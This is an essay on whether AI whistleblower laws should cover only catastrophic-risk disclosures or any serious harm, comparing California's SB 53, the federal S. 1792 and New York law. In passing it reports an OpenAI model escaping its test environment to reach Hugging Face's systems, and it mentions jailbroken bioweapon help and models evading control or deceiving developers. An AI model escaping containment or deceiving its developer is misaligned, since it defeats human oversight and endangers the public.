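# Should AI whistleblower laws protect only catastrophic-risk disclosures or all serious harms?

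## What whistleblower law protects, and why AI workers asked for more

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The United States has dozens of them, and most cover a single industry or a single kind of misconduct. Since 2024, workers at AI companies have argued that these laws don't protect them enough, because the dangers they see at work are often legal. California partly addressed this in 2025 with SB 53, which regulates the largest AI developers and protects workers who report risks of mass death or billion-dollar damage. Lawmakers and advocates now disagree about whether to protect only those reports, reports of any serious danger to the public, or also reports of harms such as biased software.

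Whistleblower law typically protects an employee who tells the authorities that their employer is breaking the law. If the employer can fire that person for it, others will keep quiet. A whistleblower statute therefore gives the worker a legal claim against an employer that retaliates. According to the Institute for Law & AI's 2025 guide for lawmakers, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the worker can usually sue or complain to a government agency, and can win money or the old job back.

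No whistleblower law covers every worker and every report. Each law defines whom it protects (its personal scope), what they may report (its material scope) and who may receive the report (the reporting channel). A report must meet all three conditions to be a protected disclosure. For example, a statute that covers only employees doesn't protect a contractor who reports a crime. If the statute also covers only reports to the government, it doesn't protect an employee who reports the crime to a newspaper.

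The argument over AI is mostly about material scope. American legislators have used three tests for it:

- A legal-violation standard protects reports of conduct that the worker reasonably believes to be unlawful. An engineer reports that the company is lying to investors about its revenue.
- A danger standard protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, lawful or not. An engineer reports that a medical chatbot, legally on sale, recommends fatal doses.
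- A catastrophic threshold protects reports of danger only above a set size. An engineer reports that a model could help someone start an epidemic. SB 53 draws its line at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind.

None of these tests requires the worker to be right; an honest and reasonable belief is generally enough. But an engineer is much better placed to judge whether a system is dangerous than whether it is illegal, so the choice of test also determines how much law a worker must know before speaking up.

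### The existing patchwork

No single federal statute covers whistleblowers in private companies, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Congress has legislated sector by sector, protecting railroad workers who report on railroad safety, food workers who report on food safety, and employees generally who complain about safety in their own workplace. As of August 2026, Congress had passed no such law for AI.

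For most people who build the leading models, the relevant law is California's, because most of the developers have their headquarters there. Labor Code section 1102.5, as reproduced by FindLaw, forbids retaliation against an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. Within that limit, the protections are broad. The employee may go to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A report counts even when reporting is part of the employee's job, as it may be for a safety tester. The employer may not retaliate because it suspects an employee has disclosed something, or punish an employee for refusing to take part in a violation. An employer who retaliates can owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 on top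 of other remedies, and a court can add attorney's fees.

The section covers employees but not independent contractors, and it does not list journalists among the permitted recipients. Employers can still act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. There also has to be a violation, and the only exception is for workers' own safety. The state's workplace notice, of which CSU Dominguez Hills publishes a copy, adds reports of unsafe working conditions. That would cover toxic fumes in a laboratory but not a product that endangers the public.

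Securities law also protects some whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees who report corporate fraud. The later Dodd-Frank Act added cash awards for useful tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts those awards at more than $2.2 billion since 2012. These laws may protect an AI worker who reports that the company misled investors about its safety testing, but not one who reports only that a system is dangerous.

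The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who disclose information they reasonably believe is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois uses nearly the same wording to protect private employees, and New York's law also covers more than legal violations. Most states do not go that far, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Where no statute applies, a worker can turn to the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Courts in many states bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy, and firing someone for reporting a public danger may qualify. But the Institute for Law & AI explains that even a worker with a lawyer can rarely predict how a court will apply this doctrine. Workers who can't tell beforehand whether a report will be protected have little encouragement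 to make it.

### A tester finds that a model can help make bioweapons

The institute's example shows how well these laws fit together. Internal tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and no law forbids the release. An employee who worked on the tests reports the result to the government through the proper channel, and the company fires them.

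Section 1102.5 does not help, because the tester has no violation to point to. The fraud statutes do not help unless the company also deceived investors, and then only the report of the deception is safe. Workplace-safety rules concern the company's own staff, while the danger here is to everyone else. A tester who made the same discovery at a federal agency would have the Whistleblower Protection Act to rely on. The private employee, with the same evidence and the same motive, has the common law and a wait for the judge's view of it. (SB 53 has since changed the answer for some testers in California, because help with biological weapons is on its list.)

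*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, observes that a developer can release a model in breach of its published safety policy, create an obvious risk, and still violate no existing law. It suggests that lawmakers consider protecting reports about a wider range of conduct, perhaps on the model of "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity.

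The test results are probably also confidential, which creates another problem for the tester. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The tester has confided in an eligible recipient but still falls outside the immunity, because the tester suspects a danger rather than a violation.

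### OpenAI's exit agreements

This was a specialist subject until the spring of 2024, when the public learned what OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been asking departing employees to sign. AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders with concerns, gives the chronology in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April. On 11 May he confirmed, in a comment on the web forum LessWrong, that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. By refusing, he risked losing equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about the company, but he wanted to stay free to speak.

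The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May. In the passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the agreement bars former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and forbids them even to acknowledge that it exists. Anyone who declined to sign or broke the terms could lose all vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The secrecy clause helps explain why the practice stayed hidden. AIWI traces the practice to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

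OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. In a memo to former employees, the company repeated that assurance, released them from non-disparagement obligations that were not mutual, and promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Altman said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back, but Vox then reported that he and other senior leaders had signed off on them. Anthropic, a rival developer, removed similar terms from its severance agreements that summer.

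One company's promise did not change the law. As Bullock and Arnold note, OpenAI or any competitor could propose the same contract again. A court might well refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if the lawsuit would fail. Kokotajlo remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

### Why a securities rule could reach the contracts

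OpenAI whistleblowers submitted formal complaints about the agreements to the SEC in June 2024, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. Many accounts date the complaint to July because a follow-up letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was sent on 1 July and became public in the middle of that month. The central provision was Rule 21F-17(a). It prohibits companies from impeding people who want to tell the SEC about potential securities violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The rule covers privately held companies, as OpenAI was.

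The whistleblowers based their case on the wording of the contracts. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and they had to waive SEC awards for tips. In 2015, in its first case against such terms, the SEC sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to fix the language, so OpenAI's reversal in May did not guarantee that it would avoid sanctions.

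AIWI knows of no publicly disclosed action by the SEC on the complaint. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley (2024), the Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, the number of employee requests to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation since 2023. The SEC still imposes fines for employment agreements that discourage whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

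The contracts were open to challenge under SEC Rule 21F-17 because they were so broad. A ban on all criticism and all unapproved disclosure also bans telling the SEC about fraud, which is enough to trigger the rule even if no fraud took place. But the rule would not protect an employee who reported only that a model could help make a weapon, because that capability is not in itself a securities violation. Enforcement also would not necessarily have freed OpenAI's former staff to speak in public, since a company can comply by adding an exception for reports to the regulator and leaving the rest of the contract unchanged.

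### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, between OpenAI's retreat and the letter to Gensler, some of the workers set out what they wanted instead in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Six of those signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. The other five were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still did, also signed. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

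Its argument starts from information. AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and they have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. While government oversight is missing, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements stop them, and the law does not fill the hole: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four principles:

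1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
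4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go to the public.

The letter sets no severity threshold. It names risks ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities to manipulation, misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that could result in human extinction, and its four principles refer only to "risk-related" concerns. It covers far more than SB 53 and asks for broader disclosure channels than most whistleblower statutes provide. But the letter does not show that its signatories object to SB 53. They wrote it more than a year before Newsom signed the law, and they addressed companies, which can promise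 more than a legislature may want to compel. Someone can want companies to tolerate criticism on every subject and still support a narrow law. AIWI's account of what the signatories did next includes Saunders's September 2024 call in the Senate for stronger whistleblower protections, but no comment from any of them on the law's scope.

### What legal scholars say is missing

Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI agree with the letter that the gap concerns dangers that are not illegal. They attribute this to law trailing technology. When the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, nobody was certain whether it was lawful. By the time courts had settled the question, new services with slightly different technology had appeared, and lower courts at first held those legal. The Supreme Court did not reverse those rulings until 2005. An employee with doubts about such a company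 in its early years would have struggled to name the law it was breaking.

Bullock and Arnold's AI example is less clear-cut than the bioweapons case. In it, a routine evaluation finds that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Some American criminal statutes are so broad that a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold call it highly uncertain whether the company broke the law, and they doubt that an employee fired for reporting the results would have any recourse.

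A fair objection is that Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke some law, and many laws count. Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019, reads the similar phrase "violation of law" in the trade-secrets statute broadly enough to include the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If Section 1102.5 is read the same way, employees of a company that lies about its tests have a violation to report. But a company that releases the same model and says nothing about the results has deceived nobody, so its employees are in the same position as the bioweapons tester.

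Katyal's own concern is discrimination by algorithms, where the difficulty is recognizing a violation. The law already forbids much discrimination, but code alone rarely reveals it, since a program may treat people unfairly only in combination with particular data. An employee who sees a skewed result often cannot tell whether it is illegal. Katyal thinks the trade-secrets immunity is useful here because the employee can take the code in confidence to a lawyer or an official who can work out whether there was a violation. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics, watchdog groups or the public.

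Bullock and Arnold favour a danger standard, limited to reports made inside the company or to the government, and it would suit their cyberattack case well. It would do less for Katyal's case, a hiring program that quietly ranks women lower. Such a program can harm thousands of applicants, yet a court might hesitate to call it a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If it is unclear whether the program is illegal, protecting the employee who reports it would take a rule that names discrimination or covers serious harm of any kind.

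## The case for protecting only catastrophic-risk disclosures

Supporters of a narrow rule accept that the law should protect people who report dangers that break no law, but only when the dangers are among the worst. California adopted this position in SB 53 in September 2025. The strength of the case depends partly on what the statute covers. It covers less than many workers hoped, though more than some of its critics have reported.

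### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also added a whistleblower chapter to the Labor Code. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

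The definitions in section 1107, also on FindLaw, do most of the narrowing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
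- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in similar form, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the last exclusion because lawful government activity can still hurt people, as the atomic tests in Nevada did. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that the statute also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs the model to carry out, however large.

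A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people that includes. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is a critical safety incident if it causes a loss, so LawAI thinks the definition might include everyone who works on information security. A court could instead limit it to the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often use them for safety testing.

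Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The section does not protect disclosures to the press or the public. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter monthly and share the reports quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. Employees may use this process if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. LawAI notes that someone could use the process properly, lose their anonymity, be fired, and have no claim under section 1107.1.

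### Every employee can still report a violation

SB 53's narrow test applies only to dangers that break no law, so these limits don't apply to all whistleblowing at California's AI companies. SB 53 adds to section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, without reducing its protections. Section 1107.1 also expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations, including violations of SB 53.

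SB 53 also banned some dangerous conduct that had been legal. A large frontier developer must now comply with its own published safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee in any department who reasonably believes that the company broke one of these rules can report it to the government, which closes part of the gap that the governor's expert group described.

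But suppose a company follows its framework and tells the truth, and its model can still help someone make a nerve agent. The safety tester who finds this can report it under SB 53. A product engineer who sees the same test results probably can't rely on that law, and has no violation to report under section 1102.5. If the danger breaks no law and could kill at most 20 people, neither statute protects either of them.

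### Does the harm have to happen first?

The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects employees only if a safety issue has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Its comparison with other whistleblower laws goes further, listing reports made before harm occurs as "Not protected".

The statute lets covered employees report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. Most entries in the definition of a critical safety incident do require actual harm, but section 1107 uses that definition to identify covered employees. What those employees may report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before the harm does. LawAI reads the law the same way. When the Public Press asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, whether employees could report before harm occurred, he answered that it would be "before or after", which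 is right for a covered employee with evidence of a catastrophic risk.

The newspaper's claim is closer to the truth for employees outside the covered group. They can report that the company failed to disclose a critical safety incident, but an event usually counts as one only after someone has been hurt or lost property. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which counts even if no one has been harmed.

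### Can a worker calculate the threshold?

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Luskin calls the threshold arbitrary and hard to prove. LawAI worries that it will discourage reports, and notes that under its wording, a risk of 49 deaths seems too small to raise with the government. New York's law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

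A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a catastrophic risk, not proof that more than 50 people would die, so part of this objection overstates what the worker has to show. The exact number hardly matters for a biological weapon, since an attack that could kill 49 people could almost certainly kill 60. The same is true of most models that escape control. A tester with strong evidence of either danger should usually meet the standard.

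The threshold is more of a problem when the possible damage is limited. A model that could take over the machinery in a factory with 30 workers poses a serious and specific danger, but nobody could reasonably expect more than 50 casualties. The statute also requires a "material" risk without giving a percentage, so a tester who thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster may not know whether that is enough.

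The reasonable-cause standard does not fix the single-incident rule. LawAI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. A worker could predict every one of those deaths correctly and still have no catastrophic risk to report. A more lenient standard of belief would not help, because the worker made no error and the legislature left this kind of danger out.

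### How the bill became narrower

Wiener's first attempt, California's *SB 1047*, would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about violations of the bill's requirements or an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." The National Law Review considered this a notable step towards what the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned the expert report published in June 2025.

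That report leaned towards a broad rule and, according to the Public Press, also described how covering contractors and third parties could benefit accountability. But SB 53 already had a catastrophic threshold. In April 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed a draft that protected reports of "critical risk", meaning death or serious injury to more than 100 people or over $1 billion in damage.

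| Version | Who could report | Which lawful dangers counted |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Employees of the developer and its contractors | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, April 2025 | Employees | Listed risks to more than 100 people or $1 billion |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Employees, plus contractors, advisers and board members working on catastrophic risk | The same figures, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct; a committee amendment cut 100 people to 50 |
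| SB 53, as enacted | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from a single incident |

The July draft also protected outside firms that help assess catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In early September the Legislature removed protection for those firms and for contractors. It also replaced "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" with "single incident", and stopped counting cyberattacks in which the model merely assists a human. The September amendments therefore made the existing catastrophic threshold harder to meet and protected fewer people.

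Nobody has said publicly who asked for each change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, records Wiener telling the committee that talks had included the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments resulted from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. When the Public Press later asked Wiener's office for names, a spokesperson said it was unable to answer. The office acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which supported the final bill.

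The letters offer some circumstantial evidence. In a July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to counting contractors as employees and to the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The Legislature had removed both by September. On contractors, it went further than the trade groups had asked, since they had suggested a separate term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors.

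### Trade secrets and opportunistic claims

In defence of the narrowing, Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have access to the protections, the number who might use them unfairly against companies "goes really high". Encode wanted to protect the public while taking seriously developers' fears that they would lose trade secrets and that whistleblowers would drag them "in public or in private".

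The burden of proof in retaliation cases lends some support to the concern that employees could misuse broad protections. Under section 1107.1, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could therefore report a supposed danger to make the dismissal much harder to defend. A broader list of reportable dangers would make it easier to find one to report. Even an honest report may reveal how a model works, which the company can't undo.

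Requiring reasonable belief screens out some invented dangers, but a company may still have to litigate to show that the belief was unreasonable. A stronger reply is that the narrow test blocks few opportunists, because an employee looking for a pretext can instead use section 1102.5, which already lets any employee in the state report any suspected violation of law. Neither Gandhi nor the trade groups' letters give figures on how often employees abuse existing whistleblower laws.

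Limiting who can receive a disclosure would protect trade secrets more directly than limiting what it can be about. SB 53 already takes this approach. It does not protect public disclosures, and it exempts covered employees' reports to the attorney general from the state's public-records law (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). A report of a danger to 20 people could go to the attorney general under the same exemption. Companies would still face more private investigations, which is part of Gandhi's concern.

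### Reports that contain dangerous knowledge

A whistleblower who reports that a model can help make a pathogen may need to include the prompts and the model's answers. That evidence would be as dangerous as the model if a malicious person obtained it. The trade groups raised a related worry that hackers or foreign adversaries might steal the risk assessments that developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They also cited the governor's expert group, which advised caution in disclosing specific vulnerabilities.

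The risk that a report could help an attacker is a good reason to control where reports go, but a poor reason to protect only catastrophic ones. The most hazardous reports are those about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 protects. A report that a chatbot recommends fatal doses of medicine, or that a driving system misses pedestrians, is far less useful to an attacker.

A secure government office for receiving reports would address the concern about leaks better, but California has only some of the protections it would need. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline must keep callers' information and identities confidential during the initial review. LawAI finds that SB 53 doesn't require anonymity or confidentiality for reports to outside authorities, and warns that this may deter whistleblowers. Anyone who cites the danger of leaks as a reason for a narrow law should want the state to fix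 this, whichever subjects the law covers.

### Better-informed reports

Safety staff run the tests and know which alarming results turn out to be harmless. LawAI sees an advantage in SB 53 covering the people who are probably best placed to judge the risks, because their reports should be better informed. The state may also be able to handle only a small number of reports. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They add that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert. An office still building its expertise could easily miss a report about a biological weapon among hundreds about lesser problems.

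But this is mostly an argument about who may report. A legislature could limit protection to safety staff and still let them report a risk that could harm 20 people. SB 53 also excludes many well-informed people, including outside evaluators and contractors who test models. Ganz and Koch consider outside evaluators the best placed to oversee models after insiders, and free of the developers' conflicting incentives. Yet a developer can still use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from warning a regulator. The office's limited capacity is a more serious objection to a broad rule, though the office could handle urgent reports first.

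### Filling only the gap that other laws leave

SB 53's sponsors argued that workers who report a safety hazard in an established industry are usually protected already, because the hazard breaks some regulation. AI is nearly unregulated, they said, so dangerous conduct may be legal and workers who report it may have no protection. They asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for a careful expansion of protections to cover reports of catastrophic risks and false statements about safety. On this view, discrimination, wage theft and fraud need no special rule for AI, because employees can already report them as violations.

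The trade groups replied that existing law already covers AI safety and that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial dangers to public health. But that act concerns fraud, and neither it nor the workplace-safety law they also cited would have protected an employee who reported a lawful model that could make weapons.

SB 53 fills only part of the gap. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to commit suicide, called this "catastrophic for that family", and conceded that it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". It almost certainly falls outside them, because the deaths would occur one at a time. If the conduct is also legal, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports it.

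How much a narrow clause adds also depends on the state. Illinois passed an AI law, SB 315, in July 2026, but its general whistleblower statute already protected reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A clause on California's model would add little there. In California, where the general law protects only reports of legal violations, the same clause gives some employees new protection.

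### The chance of passing at all

The best argument for the narrow rule may be political. A narrow protection that becomes law helps more workers than a broader one that a governor vetoes. The Public Press counted 165 industry-side opponents of SB 1047, which failed. SB 53 was narrower, won Anthropic's support, passed the committee in September by 12 votes to 1, and became law. If covering contractors and smaller dangers would have led Newsom to veto the bill, leaving them out was a reasonable compromise to protect a tester who finds a bioweapons risk.

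The record does not show that they would have. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut down their models, provided for outside audits, and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. In his veto message, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom complained that the bill focused on the largest models and did not account for how people used them. He did not complain about whistleblowers in the quoted passages. In April 2025, when SB 53 consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a public computing project, the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition.

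The narrowing did not satisfy the trade groups either. In September they still opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it, and called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" subjective even with the catastrophic threshold attached. The narrowing may have satisfied the governor's administration, but there is no public account of what the administration asked for.

A legislature can also pass a narrow law first and widen it later. But in November 2025, about six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener said there were no plans to update it.

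## The case for protecting disclosures of any serious harm

Critics of SB 53's threshold want broader protection but disagree about what it should cover. Most of the American whistleblower groups working on AI support a danger standard. The European Union instead protects reports of lawbreaking, and its AI law makes far more conduct illegal. Some lawyers and labour advocates also worry about biased hiring software, energy costs and harm to children's education, which may involve neither a crime nor a danger to safety.

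### A chatbot that harms one user at a time

Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, imagines an employee revealing early on that some AI models can make users emotionally attached to them and contribute to psychotic episodes. The disclosure would fail SB 53's single-incident test because the harm comes to one person at a time. A danger standard would probably protect it.

The people most likely to notice this pattern may work in user research or customer support, and SB 53 probably doesn't cover them. A danger standard that protects every employee would let them warn a regulator while the company can still change the product.

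Sayidali and colleagues give an example closer to frontier research. During cybersecurity tests, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this might have struggled to name a law the company was breaking or to predict a billion dollars of damage, but would have found it much easier to explain why the test setup was dangerous.

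### What the federal bill would protect

The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. It would protect people who report:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system;
- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI;
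- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill covers current and former employees and contractors at any company, so it would protect a nurse who reports a problem with a hospital's diagnostic software as well as an engineer at the company that built it. Either could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back and receive double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

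Some of the bill's supporters have worried about the words "appropriately respond". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), asks Congress to delete them. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects a report of the danger itself. Under S. 1792, a worker might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any measure it had taken. In Gantt's example, that measure might be a warning message in the chat window.

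The double burden may be lighter than it sounds, because the bill protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, and that belief can extend to the company's response. Timing is a bigger problem. A worker who discovers a danger and tells a manager the same day is reporting it before the company has had a chance to mishandle it. Read literally, the bill might not protect that report, even though most companies would want to hear about the danger before a regulator did.

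Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As written, it would not protect a researcher who reported only that a company was breaking SB 53's rules on safety frameworks. California law already protects employees in California who make such a report, so the change would matter most to contractors and people working elsewhere. It would also cover reports of violations of state rules on AI discrimination. Gitau and colleagues concede that covering state violations in a federal statute would complicate the law, but they would limit the addition to laws about AI.

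Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes protecting employees who report that a company has ignored its own safety protocols. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni, released in 2024. Workers could then point to a written standard, although a vague protocol would leave them little to report.

### Where the proposals in Congress stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day Grassley introduced it, and was still a proposal in August 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. But filing an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 17 June lists other amendments to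 the same bill that were submitted and "ordered to lie on the table", where they stay unless someone calls them up. S. 1792 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

The Great American AI Act is a much larger proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They published it as a discussion draft to seek comments and had not yet introduced it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but criticises its whistleblower section, which protects only reports of federal lawbreaking and so would add little to California's general law.

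The draft could even leave some workers in California worse off. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Commentators disagree about which laws that covers, but even the narrow readings Bullock describes include SB 53. If a court decided that SB 53's whistleblower chapter was blocked along with the rest of the law, a safety tester in California would lose the right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law and get nothing equivalent in return. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to fix the draft's whistleblower section.

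### New York's general law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But the act uses that definition only to decide what developers must assess and disclose. For whistleblowers, New York relies on section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers every private employer and has a lower threshold for protection.

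The original RAISE bill had its own section protecting employees and contractors, which was later deleted. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that his office thought the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). Cooley attributes the deletion to amendments the governor signed in March 2026, but MultiState reported it in June 2025, the week after the Legislature passed the bill, so the section had probably been removed by then.

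Bores's explanation is largely correct. Section 740, as published in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report an activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation* records that, before a 2021 reform, private employees had to show an actual violation of law that also created such a danger. A reasonable belief in either is now enough. The section also protects people who report as part of their job and people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity.

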